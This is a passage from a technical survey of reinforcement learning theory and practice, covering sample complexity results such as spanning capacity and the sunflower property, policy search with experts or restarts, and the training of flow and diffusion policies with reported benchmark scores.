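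An optimal agent earns 1 at the end of either group, so the optimal Q-function is the same in both and doesn't help the learner tell them apart. But a learner that has only the data should stick to the safe action, and then it matters a lot which group it is in. It can find out by comparing the coins, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by waiting until the same state appears twice in the data, which takes about √S samples. If it guesses, it loses about half a point on average, however small Δ is.

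Liu and colleagues then separate the difficulty of estimating values from that of choosing a safe policy given the remaining uncertainty. For each, they list three conditions that overcome it. For example, completeness helps with estimation, and a clear gap between the best action and the rest helps with choosing a policy. Any estimation condition works with any policy condition, but one of the estimation conditions also needs a special kind of data, so three of the nine pairings require it.

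| Assumptions | Data | Are few samples enough? |
|---|---|---|
| linear optimal Q-function | generative model | no (Weisz and colleagues) |
| linear optimal Q-function, constant gap | generative model | yes |
| linear optimal Q-function, constant gap | online | no (Wang and colleagues) |
| low coverability | online | no (Jia and colleagues) |
| low coverability, completeness | online | yes (Xie and colleagues) |
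| low coverability, realizability | local simulator | yes (Mhammedi and colleagues) |
| completeness | offline, covers all policies | yes |
| completeness | offline, covers the best policy | no (Liu and colleagues) |

### Few samples, too much computing

A "yes" in the table means that the data contain enough information, but extracting it may take too long. GOLF has to search the whole class for the most promising function that fits the data, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for neural networks. The algorithm that Mhammedi and colleagues use for their result on coverability and realizability has the same problem. They also give a more practical algorithm, but it needs a stricter form of coverability and stronger assumptions about values.

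Some problems of this kind can be solved with few samples but probably take any algorithm exponential computing time. Kane and colleagues study environments with three actions, no randomness except in the rewards, and optimal values that are linear in known features for both states and state-action pairs. Algorithms exist that need few samples in these environments. But if 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, cannot be solved in less than exponential time, then the number of computing steps must grow exponentially, with an exponent of roughly the fourth root of the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller.

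Kane and colleagues build such a puzzle into the environment. Each state records a true-or-false setting of the puzzle's variables, and the agent's actions change them. A policy can earn a good reward only by reaching a solution. Until then, the rewards are almost always 0, so they don't guide the search. The learner can work out the puzzle's conditions from how the environment behaves, so it has the information it needs, but it still has to solve the puzzle. Linear regression, by contrast, needs few samples and little computation.

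It is still an open question whether an algorithm can learn with linear Bellman complete classes efficiently in both samples and computation. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, explain why the usual methods fail. Bonuses of the kind that UCB-VI adds are not linear in the features, so adding them takes the values out of the class. Optimism over whole functions, as in GOLF, keeps the values in the class but leads to an optimization problem with no known efficient algorithm.

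Their own algorithm avoids both. Suppose there are two features, and two policies have average features (1, 0) and (0, 1) at some step. If a third policy averages (0.5, 0.5), its expected value from that step on, under any fixed way of continuing, is halfway between those of the first two, so the learner doesn't need to run it. With d features, about d policies per step are enough to predict all the others. The algorithm finds these policies one step at a time, estimates the rewards, and then plans.

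The algorithm's sample count and computing time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε if the number of actions is finite. It requires deterministic transitions, although starting states and rewards may be random. When transitions are also random, the only known efficient method takes time exponential in the number of actions.

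## The cost of searching a class of policies

Value-based methods such as GOLF need a class of candidate Q-functions that contains the optimal one, and the class must often be Bellman complete as well. Many practical methods instead search for a good policy directly. The learner then has only a policy class Π and tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in Π, even if a better one exists outside it.

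Searching a class of policies is appealing because a good policy can be much simpler than its value function. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze within H steps to earn a reward of 1, and its state is a floor plan with its own position marked. If all the walls connect to the outer wall, the robot eventually gets out by keeping its left hand on the wall, a rule that uses only the squares next to it. The rule's value in a given state is 1 if the remaining route fits in the steps left and 0 otherwise, and computing it requires tracing that route through the plan. The rule is not optimal, because the robot may walk into every dead end, but a small class of such rules may still contain a good one.

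Li adds that policy learning needs weaker assumptions. Taking the greedy policy for each function in a class of Q-functions gives a policy class that is no larger, and it contains an optimal policy if the Q-functions include the optimal one. There is no similar way to turn a policy class into a class of Q-functions. Guarantees that rely on a correct value class can also fail badly when the class is only slightly wrong.

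For some policy classes, every learner needs at least as many samples as the smallest of Aᴴ, |Π| and SA, while other classes of the same size need few samples. Jia and colleagues looked for a quantity that distinguishes the two kinds of class.

### Spanning capacity

Take an environment with no randomness, run every policy in Π from the starting state, and count the different state-action pairs that the policies reach at step h. The spanning capacity is the largest count that any such environment allows:

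C_span(Π) = the largest number of state-action pairs that Π can reach at one step, over all steps and all deterministic environments

It depends on the policy class and not on the environment that the learner actually faces.

If there is only one decision to make, as when a doctor chooses one treatment per patient, a deterministic environment has one starting state and at most A actions, so C_span is at most A. This holds no matter how many kinds of patients there are or how complicated the rules for choosing treatments are.

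In the class from an earlier section, each policy takes action 1 in one state and action 0 everywhere else. This class allows only H + 1 action sequences, so C_span is H + 1.

If Π contains every possible policy and there are enough states to give each action sequence its own, the environment can be a full tree, and C_span is Aᴴ. With fewer states it is at most SA. Here are some classes with two actions and 50 steps:

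| Policies in the class | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|
| action 1 in one state, 0 elsewhere | 51 |
| action 1 in at most two states | 1,276 |
| action 1 in at most three states | 20,876 |
| free choice in one fixed state per step, 0 elsewhere | at most 51 |
| every policy, with enough states | 10¹⁵ |

The fourth class has 2⁵⁰ policies, but its capacity is tiny. At each step, the policies can differ in only one state, so each step adds at most one new pair.

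Spanning capacity is also the largest coverability that Π can have in any environment, random or not. If a transition is random, making it always lead to the next state from which the policies can reach the most state-action pairs never lowers coverability. The coverability of the actual environment may be much lower than the spanning capacity.

### What it costs with a generative model

Jia and colleagues show that no learner can avoid a cost proportional to C_span. Take the deterministic environment and the step with the largest count, and make every reachable pair at that step a fair gamble, except one with slightly better odds. Each policy reaches exactly one of these pairs, so, as in the tree of gambles described earlier, the learner has to sample nearly all of them. This takes about

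C_span · log(1/δ)/ε² samples,

even if the learner knows all the transitions and has a generative model. The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that some class is this hard, while this bound holds for every class.

A generative model also makes this number nearly sufficient. The learner builds trees of sampled transitions, as in the method that costs Aᴴ, but samples only those state-action pairs that some policy in Π can reach in the tree so far. Each finished tree is a small deterministic environment, so it contains at most H · C_span pairs. Every policy follows one path through it, and the reward on that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. With about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees, all the estimates are accurate at once, for a total of about

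H · C_span · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² transitions.

Suppose there are a trillion states, 50 steps and two actions, and each policy takes action 1 in at most two states. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 12,000 trees are enough, each with at most 64,000 transitions. The total is under a billion transitions, fewer than one per thousand states.

The method needs only a local simulator, because it samples actions only in states it has already seen. If transitions are deterministic, it also works online, since the agent can return to a state by repeating the actions that led there.

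### One adjustable number is enough to make it exponential

Spanning capacity can be very large even for very simple policies. Suppose the state includes a number x between 0 and 1, and each policy takes action 1 if x is at least a threshold θ and action 0 otherwise. The policies differ only in θ.

An environment can separate these policies by binary search. The first state is 0.5. If the agent takes action 1, its threshold is at most 0.5 and the next state is 0.25. If it takes action 0, the next state is 0.75. Each step halves the range of possible thresholds, so after H steps the policies follow 2ᴴ different paths. With 50 steps, this class has a spanning capacity of about 10¹⁵, provided that θ has enough decimal places.

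Li proves a general version of this and applies it to linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of features for each action and choose the action with the largest sum. Even with two features, the class of linear policies includes threshold rules, so its spanning capacity is exponential in H.

Neither Li nor Jia and colleagues calculate the spanning capacity of a neural network, so what follows is an inference. Adding policies to a class never lowers its spanning capacity, and a network that receives x as an input can copy the threshold rules. The usual network classes should therefore also have a capacity exponential in H, if their weights are precise enough. In the worst case, searching such a class takes nearly as many samples as trying random actions, so when a network learns quickly, the reason must lie in the environment or in the way training uses it.

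### Online learning can cost more

A number of samples polynomial in C_span is enough with a generative model, but Jia and colleagues prove that it isn't enough online. In the tabular setting, by contrast, online learning needs hardly more samples than learning with a generative model.

The environment consists of 2²ᴴ combination locks, where H is the number of steps in an episode, and each episode starts in a random lock. With 50 steps there are about 10³⁰ locks, so the learner almost never sees the same one twice. Each lock has a good chain and a bad chain of states, and the learner can't tell from a state which chain it is on. One policy, unknown to the learner, is the best in the class. In a small fraction of the locks, roughly ε, following this policy keeps the learner on the good chain and gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. Everywhere else the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

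In any one lock, the policies that ever take action 1 all use different action sequences, so an episode tests at most one of them, with a single coin flip. The learner therefore needs about as many episodes as there are policies, or 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ can be chosen when building the class. With a local simulator, the learner could return to the same lock and try many sequences.

The spanning capacity is at most about H^(4ℓ+2), because for any ℓ locks, only a few policies take action 1 in all of them. A deterministic environment can separate the policies only by leading the agent through states from several locks, and after ℓ locks only a few policies remain to separate.

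C_span³/ε⁵ episodes are not always enough. If ℓ = 6 and ε shrinks exponentially with H, then 1/ε⁶ eventually exceeds any fixed power of H times 1/ε⁵. A larger ℓ rules out any other polynomial in the same way. Li leaves open whether a small spanning capacity at least guarantees that the number of episodes needed is at most 1/ε raised to a power that grows like log C_span.

### The sunflower property

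Online learning becomes sample-efficient again if the policies in Π are variations on a few core policies. The sunflower property makes this precise with two numbers, K and D. The class must have K core policies, and each policy in Π must have a set of at most D special states, called its petal. Between one special state and the next, the policy's choices must always match those of some core policy.

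In the class of policies that take action 1 in at most two states, each policy's petal is the set of states where it takes action 1. The core contains the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each step h, the policy that takes action 1 at step h and action 0 at every other step. These step-h policies match what a policy in the class does when it takes action 1 in a petal state and then takes action 0 until it reaches another. So K = H + 1 and D = 2, regardless of the number of states.

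The algorithm that uses this structure, POPLER, works in three stages:

1. It runs core policies chosen at random. An episode counts as evidence for every policy in Π whose choices it matches. This is importance sampling, but the weights are at most K instead of Aᴴ.
2. For each policy, it estimates how often the policy reaches each of its special states. If the probability is above roughly ε/D, the learner goes to that state repeatedly and runs random core policies from there.
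3. For each policy, it assembles the pieces between special states into a small table, calculates the policy's value from the table, and then picks the policy with the highest value.

Ignoring the rarely reached special states adds an error of at most about ε/D each, or ε in total. Spanning capacity limits the work in the second stage. If we take the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state at a given step, these probabilities add up to at most C_span. So only about D · C_span/ε special states can be worth visiting, even if the petals of all the policies together contain billions.

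The bound, in online episodes and up to further logarithms, is

(1/ε² + H · D⁶ · C_span/ε⁴) · K² · log(|Π|/δ).

For the class with at most two special states, 50 steps and ε = 0.1, POPLER's figure is about 10¹⁴ episodes before the last factor, compared with 10¹⁷ for random actions. Neither is practical, but going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies POPLER's figure by about 30 and the figure for random actions by 10¹⁵.

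The sunflower property isn't enough without a small spanning capacity. Suppose each policy types one eight-letter password, and types "a" whenever it is off that password's path. The eight states on the path form the policy's petal, and a core of 201 policies, which type at most one letter other than "a", covers the rest. The spanning capacity is still 26⁸, and the learner has to guess the password.

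Nobody has shown that the property is necessary. Li reports that it holds with small K and D in every example in the thesis known to be learnable online, but those examples are a limited set of hand-built classes.

### When low coverability doesn't help

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment a policy class could face, and the actual environment may be much easier. Jia and colleagues asked whether the number of samples a learner needs with a generative model could depend instead on the coverability of the actual environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that in general it can't.

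In this version of the combination lock, the agent sees pictures instead of its state. At each step it is either in a good room, where one of two buttons is correct, or in a bad room, which replaces the pit. Each policy in Π is a fixed list of H buttons that ignores the pictures, so with 50 steps there are 2⁵⁰ policies and log|Π| is only about 35. Each step has two hidden rooms and two buttons, so coverability is at most 4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put it at 2 because they count states instead of state-action pairs.

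Each picture belongs to one room, but the learner doesn't know which. At each step after the first, 2⁵⁰ pictures show the good room and nearly 2¹⁰⁰ show the bad one, assigned at random. If the learner asks the generative model about a picture of its own choosing, that picture will almost certainly show the bad room. If it starts from the genuine first picture and presses a button, it gets a picture it has never seen, which could show either room, and pressing the button again gives another new picture. The only useful signal is the reward at the end, which only one list of buttons in 10¹⁵ earns.

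The class contains an optimal policy and is even policy complete, which means that, whatever policy the agent will follow later, the class has a rule for the current step that picks the best action in every state. Here that rule is to press the right button, since both buttons are equally useless in the bad room. The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π.

Mhammedi and colleagues showed that value-based learning can succeed at such low coverability with a local simulator, but the number of samples it needs grows with log|F|, where F is a class of functions that contains the optimal Q-function. The Q-value of a picture depends on its room, so F would need a function for every way of sorting the pictures into rooms. With 50 steps, log|F| would be about 2 × 10¹⁸.

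But if we knew that only a thousand ways of sorting the pictures were possible, log|F| would be about 42 and value-based learning would be feasible. The policy class would not change, because its policies ignore the pictures, so a learner with only this class would still need exponentially many samples. A class of Q-functions can contain information about what the states mean even when a class of policies contains none. Li describes this as a strict separation between the two approaches.

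Researchers had long suspected that policy learning can't explore, and earlier work traced the problem to policy-gradient training, whose updates can become vanishingly small when rewards are rare. In the picture lock, a better training method wouldn't help, because the samples don't contain the information needed to find a good policy.

### Asking an expert

One way to learn despite a large spanning capacity is to ask an expert. Li studies an expert who, for any state and action, gives the expected reward of taking that action and then following the expert's own policy.

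If the expert's policy belongs to Π, the cost no longer depends on C_span. An algorithm called AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, keeps a weight for each policy in Π. In each episode it draws a policy according to the weights, runs it up to a random step, and asks the expert to value every action in the state it has reached. It then raises the weights of the policies that would have chosen the highly valued actions. This takes about

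H² · log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes,

and A questions per episode. For the 2⁵⁰ button lists, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about ten million episodes, leaving out constants. The algorithm also works if the expert only names the best action.

If the expert's policy lies outside Π, the expert's advice can be useless. In Li's example, the agent first walks down a tree with two branches at each fork. At one hidden leaf, pressing a particular button gives a reward of 1. From every other leaf, the agent moves to a random one of 2ᴴ final states, each with its own correct button, which also gives a reward of 1.

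The expert knows all the correct buttons, so at any fork in the tree it truthfully answers that both branches are worth 1. But each policy in Π follows a route to only one leaf and always presses the same button in the final states, which is correct about half the time. A policy does better only if it reaches the hidden leaf, and the expert's answers in the tree don't help the learner find it. The learner must either check about C_span leaves or learn the correct buttons for a large share of the 2ᴴ final states.

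The expert in this example is optimal, and one policy in Π earns just as much, so it isn't enough for the class to contain a policy that performs as well as the expert. Li notes that the assumption is hard to defend when Π is a neural network and the experts are people who label its actions, since nobody has reason to think the network can reproduce their judgement exactly.

### Restarting from well-spread states

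Another form of help is a distribution μ that covers the states the policies in Π are likely to reach. The learner can start an episode from a state drawn from μ, so it doesn't have to find those states itself.

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), an algorithm from 2003, uses such restarts to learn a policy from the last step to the first. It draws states from μ at the last step and picks the rule in Π that earns the most reward there. It then moves back one step at a time, each time picking the rule that does best when followed by the rules it has already chosen. If the class is policy complete, the number of samples PSDP needs is polynomial in A, H, 1/ε, log|Π| and the concentrability of μ.

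If we assume only that Π contains an optimal policy, PSDP can fail even with two steps. It chooses the last rule by its average over μ, which may include states that the agent never reaches from the real start. PSDP may therefore choose a rule that does well in those states instead of the optimal one, and then choose the first rule to suit that wrong last rule. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that PSDP succeeds if μ contains only states that policies in Π visit, in the same proportions, but in the worst case it needs a number of samples exponential in H. It is unknown whether another algorithm could do better with such a class.

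When Π doesn't contain an optimal policy, they prove that no algorithm can rely on restarts alone. They add decoy rooms to the picture lock. The agent never reaches these from the real start, but μ includes them. They behave like good rooms except that the rewards for the last two buttons are swapped, and the bad room now pays 1 half the time. A restart lands in a good room a quarter of the time, in a decoy a quarter of the time and in a bad room otherwise:

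| Buttons pressed after a restart | From a good room | From a decoy | From a bad room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all correct except the last | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any other sequence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After a restart, every sequence wins exactly half the time, so restarts give the learner no information about which one is right. The learner can only try the 2ᴴ sequences in ordinary episodes from the real start.

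### Restarts combined with a simulator

A learner that can both restart from μ and return to any picture it has seen can solve the decoy problem. It takes a picture from the last step and presses each button many times. In a good room one button always gives a reward, in a decoy the other one does, and in a bad room each gives a reward half the time. The learner can therefore sort the last step's pictures into three groups. It then goes back one step, tries each button repeatedly from the same picture, and checks which groups the next pictures fall into. It repeats this one step at a time until it reaches the start.

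Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this into a general algorithm, PLHR, for Block MDPs. It draws a moderate number of observations from μ and treats them as the states of a small table. To fill in the transitions, it runs test policies from each newly seen observation and compares the rewards to decide which observations in the table the new one behaves like. The finished table, which they call a policy emulator, predicts the value of every policy in Π to within ε, though it doesn't fully describe the environment.

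The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of hidden situations, A, H, 1/ε, log|Π|, and a stricter version of concentrability, which measures how much more often a single transition can lead to a state than μ produces that state. The class doesn't have to contain an optimal policy, and the learner needs no list of candidate decoders. The proof doesn't extend beyond Block MDPs.

| Help available | Condition on the policy class | Samples needed |
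|---|---|---|
| generative model or local simulator | none | proportional to C_span |
| none (online) | none | can exceed any polynomial in C_span |
| none (online) | small C_span and sunflower property | polynomial |
| expert | contains the expert's policy | polynomial, without C_span |
| expert | none | can be proportional to C_span |
| restarts | policy complete | polynomial |
| restarts | contains an optimal policy | unknown; exponential in H for PSDP |
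| restarts | none | can be exponential in H |
| restarts and local simulator | none, but only for Block MDPs | polynomial |

Applying the table to neural policies again takes some inference. Nobody can check whether a large network class is policy complete or contains a human expert's exact policy, so the safest rows are those with no condition on the class. Of these, only the last guarantees learning from a polynomial number of samples when spanning capacity is exponential, and it requires a simulator that can start from well-spread states and return to any state already seen. A simulated robot may allow this, but a physical one usually doesn't. A network that learns only from ordinary episodes and rewards needs an environment that is easier than the worst case, as many of the video games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied were.

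## What a policy network can represent and what richer ones cost

The learners in the last section compared all the policies in a class. Practical methods start from one setting of a network's weights and adjust it a little after each batch of episodes, in whatever direction seems to raise the reward. How well this works depends partly on the form of the network's output. When an action is a continuous number, such as the force at a robot's joint, the policy is usually Gaussian, meaning that the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve and the agent draws its action from that curve. Some newer policies can produce almost any distribution of actions, but they are harder to train.

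### The policy gradient

Write θ for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy they define. The direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected reward fastest is

gradient of V(π_θ) = average over episodes of Σₕ ∇ log π_θ(aₕ | sₕ) · Aₕ(sₕ, aₕ)

- ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in state s. The learner can compute it from the network alone.
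- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, meaning how much better action a is than what the policy usually does in that state.
- The average runs over episodes that the agent plays with its current policy.

The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. The transition probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the learner doesn't have to know them.

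The estimate is noisy. Suppose an episode has one step, the bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and action a earns 10 + 0.1 · a on average. Raising the mean by 1 raises the expected reward by 0.1, so the true gradient is 0.1. For this curve ∇ log π is simply a, and each episode gives one estimate, which is a times some measure of how well the action did:

| Measure of how well the action did | Typical error of one estimate | Episodes until the error is as small as the gradient |
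|---|---|---|
| total reward, 10 + 0.1 · a | 10 | 10,000 |
| exact advantage, 0.1 · a | 0.14 | 2 |
| advantage plus luck with standard deviation 1 | 1 | 100 |

Using the advantage helps because the constant 10 gives no information about which action is better. The last row is the realistic case, since the learner has to estimate the advantage from the rewards that followed, which depend on every later random transition and action. Narrowing the curve to a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the last row to 10,000 episodes, because the learner is then comparing actions that barely differ.

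Noisy estimates make large updates risky, so PPO, the algorithm from the earlier experiments on games, limits them. Its objective multiplies the advantage of each recorded action by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops increasing once that ratio is about 0.2 away from 1 in the favourable direction. If the old policy took a good action 10% of the time, raising this above 12% doesn't improve the objective until PPO collects new episodes.

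### Gradients through the action

A learner with a Q-network, a network that estimates Q(s, a), can get a gradient in another way. It writes the action as a = mean + standard deviation × z, where z is a random draw, and applies the chain rule:

change in Q per change in weights = (change in Q per change in action) × (change in action per change in weights)

In the example, Q rises by 0.1 per unit of a, whatever the value of z, so one draw gives the exact gradient. Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-Flow* that such gradients work better in practice than the main alternative, which imitates recorded actions and gives good ones more weight.

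The method reduces noise but introduces bias. The learner trains the Q-network to match values, not slopes, so the estimates can be nearly right while their slopes are badly wrong. The policy then shifts towards actions whose values the network overestimates. When the data are fixed, learners usually add a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The method also requires continuous actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two buttons.

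### Three sources of error

The final policy π̂ can fall short of the best possible value V* for three separate reasons. Let π_Π be the best policy in the class, and let π_data be the policy in the class that does best on the data. Then

V* − V(π̂) = [V* − V(π_Π)] + [V(π_Π) − V(π_data)] + [V(π_data) − V(π̂)]

The bracketed terms are the representation error (from the limits of the policy class), the data error (from the finite sample) and the training error (from imperfect optimization). The learning goal in the earlier sections compares π̂ only with the best policy in Π, so it leaves out the representation error.

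Adding policies to a class cannot raise the representation error or lower the spanning capacity. It usually raises the data error, and its effect on the training error depends on the method. Making the network wider or deeper also enlarges the class, but it brings its own training problems. The distribution of actions can be changed without changing the network's width or depth.

### Left or right of an obstacle

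Suppose a robot steers around an obstacle by choosing a number. At −1 it passes on the left, at +1 it passes on the right, and between −0.5 and 0.5 it crashes. Half of the human drivers in its data steer to −1 and half to +1. The bell curve that best fits these data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a robot that samples its steering from this curve crashes 38% of the time. If the robot always uses the mean, it crashes every time. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, call this mode averaging.

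The class contains good policies, and the averaging comes from copying drivers who disagree. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 crashes only 0.6% of the time. Training on rewards would move the mean away from the centre, because the crash rate is highest at a mean of 0 and a small shift to either side lowers it.

### If one action is always enough

A serious objection to richer policies is that they have almost no representation error left to remove when the agent observes the full state. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, as the first section explained, and a Gaussian policy can come arbitrarily close to it by shrinking its standard deviation. Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) accept this in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* but argue that richer policies help with exploration.

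Suppose passing on the left earns more reward than passing on the right, but the robot has already settled on the right with a standard deviation of 0.2. An action that passes on the left is then 7.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the robot will almost never try it. A policy with two peaks can keep trying both sides.

*PolicyFlow* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares policies on a task where an agent starts in the middle of a square, equally far from six equally good goals. Over 1,000 recorded paths per method, a Gaussian policy trained with PPO reached only some of the goals, and two richer policies, trained with FPO and DPPO, also collapsed onto a few. The most even spread came from a rich policy trained with an extra term that pushes its actions apart, so the ability to represent many routes wasn't enough to keep them in use. Yang and colleagues say that an optimal policy should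 reach each goal about equally often, but an agent that always goes to the same goal earns just as much reward, so variety is required only if the objective rewards it.

Some objectives have optimal policies with several peaks. Entropy-regularised learning adds a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping actions unpredictable, which makes the optimal probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If an agent is steering around an obstacle, passing on either side is worth 1, a crash is worth 0 and α = 0.2, then steering to either side is e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as steering into the middle. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it can't represent this distribution. The optimal policy can also have several peaks when a learner with fixed data must stay close to the recorded behaviour. It multiplies the frequency of each action in the data by a factor that grows with the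 action's Q-value, so it can inherit peaks from the data.

The disagreeing drivers are an example of imitating varied demonstrations. Training on rewards afterwards can make the difference between policy types matter less. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) tested three agents that had to cover three landmarks. A flow policy (a richer type, described below) and a Gaussian policy both learned from the same demonstrations and then from rewards. In 64 attempts from one starting position, each policy covered all the landmarks 63 times. The flow policy used one assignment of agents to landmarks 35 times and another 28 times, while the Gaussian policy always used the same one.

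Hidden information is another exception, because the theorem about deterministic policies assumes that the agent observes the state. Suppose one side of the obstacle is blocked, with left and right equally likely, and the robot can't see which and doesn't remember its last attempt. If it always tries the left, it has a 50% chance of staying stuck forever. If it picks a side at random each time, it gets through in two attempts on average. A robot with memory does better with the deterministic rule "if one side fails, try the other", because it can infer the missing part of the state from its failed attempt.

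### How flow and diffusion policies produce an action

*Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the richer policies as a = g(s, z), a function that turns the state and some random noise into an action. A Gaussian policy only shifts and stretches the noise. A flow policy moves it to the action in small steps:

1. Draw a starting point x from a standard bell curve and set a clock τ to 0.
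2. Give the network s, x and τ. It returns a velocity.
3. Move x a short way at that velocity and advance the clock.
4. Repeat until τ = 1. The final x is the action.

To learn from demonstrations, the learner picks a recorded action x₁, a random starting point x₀ and a random time τ. It computes the point τ · x₁ + (1 − τ) · x₀ on the straight line between them and trains the network to output the line's velocity, x₁ − x₀, at that point. This is ordinary regression and doesn't require running the steps above.

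At the obstacle, many of these lines cross. Suppose x = 0.3 halfway through. The line could run from −0.4 to the right-hand action +1, with velocity 1.4, or from 1.6 to the left-hand action −1, with velocity −2.6. Starting at −0.4 is 3.3 times as likely, so the average velocity is about +0.47, and x moves right. As x gets closer to one side, the lines that lead to the other side become too unlikely to affect the average much. With accurate training and enough steps, positive starting points end at +1, negative ones end at −1, and almost none end in between.

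A diffusion policy also starts from noise and refines it, but it adds fresh random noise at every step. In training, the learner adds noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can be removed. According to Nahim and colleagues, diffusion takes 5 to 100 runs of the network per action, and flows take 1 to 10. In timings by Dong, Zhang and Cheng, a standard Gaussian policy took 0.15 milliseconds per action, and diffusion policies with 20 steps took 1.1 to 1.7 milliseconds. Their own policy took 0.46 milliseconds with two steps. It can use so few because its network predicts the average velocity over a long interval instead of the velocity at one moment.

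The extra steps make both kinds of gradient harder to compute. PPO needs the probability density of each action, which a formula gives directly for a Gaussian policy. For a flow policy, computing it means adding up how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points along the whole path. PolicyFlow avoids this sum with an approximation that compares the old and new velocities at points on a straight line.

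A gradient through the action passes back through every step. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, ten steps multiply it by about 58 and fifty steps by more than 600 million. If each step halves it, ten steps shrink it by a factor of about a thousand.

### How much flexibility the data can support

*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (Vu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of the representation and data errors of diffusion policies. Its central quantity, K, limits how sharply the network's adjustment to a partly denoised action can change as that action changes. With K = 10, moving the partly denoised action by 0.1 changes the adjustment by at most 1.

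In a diffusion policy, the noise at each step scatters the action, and the network has to pull it back to the target. A pull of strength K leaves a mean squared error proportional to 1/K. At the noise level used in the experiment, the typical error in one dimension is about 0.16 for K = 10 and 0.05 for K = 100. Near a smooth optimum, the loss of value grows with the squared error, so it is also proportional to 1/K. In general, provably no network with the same limit on how sharply it varies does better, even if several actions are equally good. A Gaussian policy can become precise by lowering its standard deviation, but a diffusion policy needs a sharply varying network to do the same.

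Suppose m numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state, W measures the size of the network, and the learner has n simulated episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap to the best policy is at most about

1/K + W^(−2/m) + √(W · K / n)

The first two terms are representation error, and they shrink as the network becomes sharper and larger. The last term is data error, which grows with both sharpness and size. The best compromise lets K grow in proportion to n^(2/(m+6)), and the gap then shrinks in proportion to n^(-2/(m+6)). Halving the gap takes 16 times as many episodes if m = 2, 64 times if m = 6 and about 8,000 times if m = 20. The theorem has no term for training error because it assumes that the learner finds the policy in the class with the highest average reward on the data.

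If the network's design guarantees that it always pulls the action towards some centre, the last term no longer depends on K, so the data error doesn't have to grow with K. In a test with such a design, the error fell as K rose and then levelled off.

Vu and colleagues tested an unrestricted network on a task with a two-dimensional state, ten decisions and 50 policy-gradient updates. They tried 13 values of K from 2 to 512 and averaged over 50 runs. With 256 episodes per update, the excess cost over a reference policy was 71 at K = 2, was lowest at K = 48 and rose to 129 at K = 512. More data moved the best K upwards:

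| Episodes per update | Best K | Excess cost at that K |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 44.2 |
| 256 | 48 | 37.1 or 27.1 (the paper prints both) |
| 2,048 | 64 | 16.4 |

The formula predicts that K grows 2.4-fold from the top row to the bottom row. In the experiment it doubled on a coarse grid, which is good agreement. But the experiment doesn't isolate the data error. Vu and colleagues report that training became unstable at large K, so part of the rise in cost is training error, which the theory leaves out.

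### Unstable gradients or a lost shape

Doo and colleagues studied training error in a simple setting where the state is fixed and an action is a point in the plane. The recorded actions lie along a rolled-up spiral or two interlocking spirals, and the reward increases along the curve. A good policy should choose actions in the high-reward part without leaving the curve.

FBRAC and FQL, two ways of training a flow policy, were each tested with a strong and a weak penalty for leaving the data. FBRAC sends the gradient of the Q-function back through all the steps of the flow. It reproduced the spirals accurately under the strong penalty, but training became unstable under the weak penalty, where the value estimates have to guide training. FQL trains a second network to map noise to an action in one step, and sends the gradient only through that network. This was more stable, but the one-step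 network couldn't reproduce the spirals.

The paper's own method, Q-Flow, avoids the choice by giving values to half-finished actions. A flow adds no noise after the start, so each half-finished action leads to only one final action, and its value is that action's Q-value. Q-Flow trains a network to predict this value and adds the gradient of the prediction to the velocities the flow learns from the data. This corrects each step without backpropagating through the others. On both spirals, Q-Flow kept the shape under the strong penalty and found the high-reward part under the weak one.

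They then used OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the learner has only recorded data. The table shows average scores out of 100 over 50 tasks. The second protocol adds several newer training techniques and uses some different tasks:

| Method | Policy | First protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Gaussian | 31.0 | 39.1 |
| FBRAC | flow, gradient through all steps | 28.6 | 10.0 |
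| FQL | one-step copy of a flow | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Q-Flow | flow, values for half-finished actions | 54.4 | 47.5 |

FBRAC can represent more policies than FQL or ReBRAC but did worse than both under each protocol, so in these tasks its training error outweighed its greater expressivity. Q-Flow's lead also depends on the task. In the largest maze for a four-legged robot, it beat ReBRAC 40 to 26 under the first protocol but lost 41 to 54 under the second. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers that used the same protocols.

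### A rich policy with a small editor

Another solution is never to send a value gradient through the rich policy. *EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for learning online with the help of recorded data, uses two networks. The base, a diffusion policy, is trained only by imitation. The editor, a small Gaussian policy, takes an action from the base and adds a correction of limited size. It learns this correction from the gradient of the Q-function, which has to pass through only one step.

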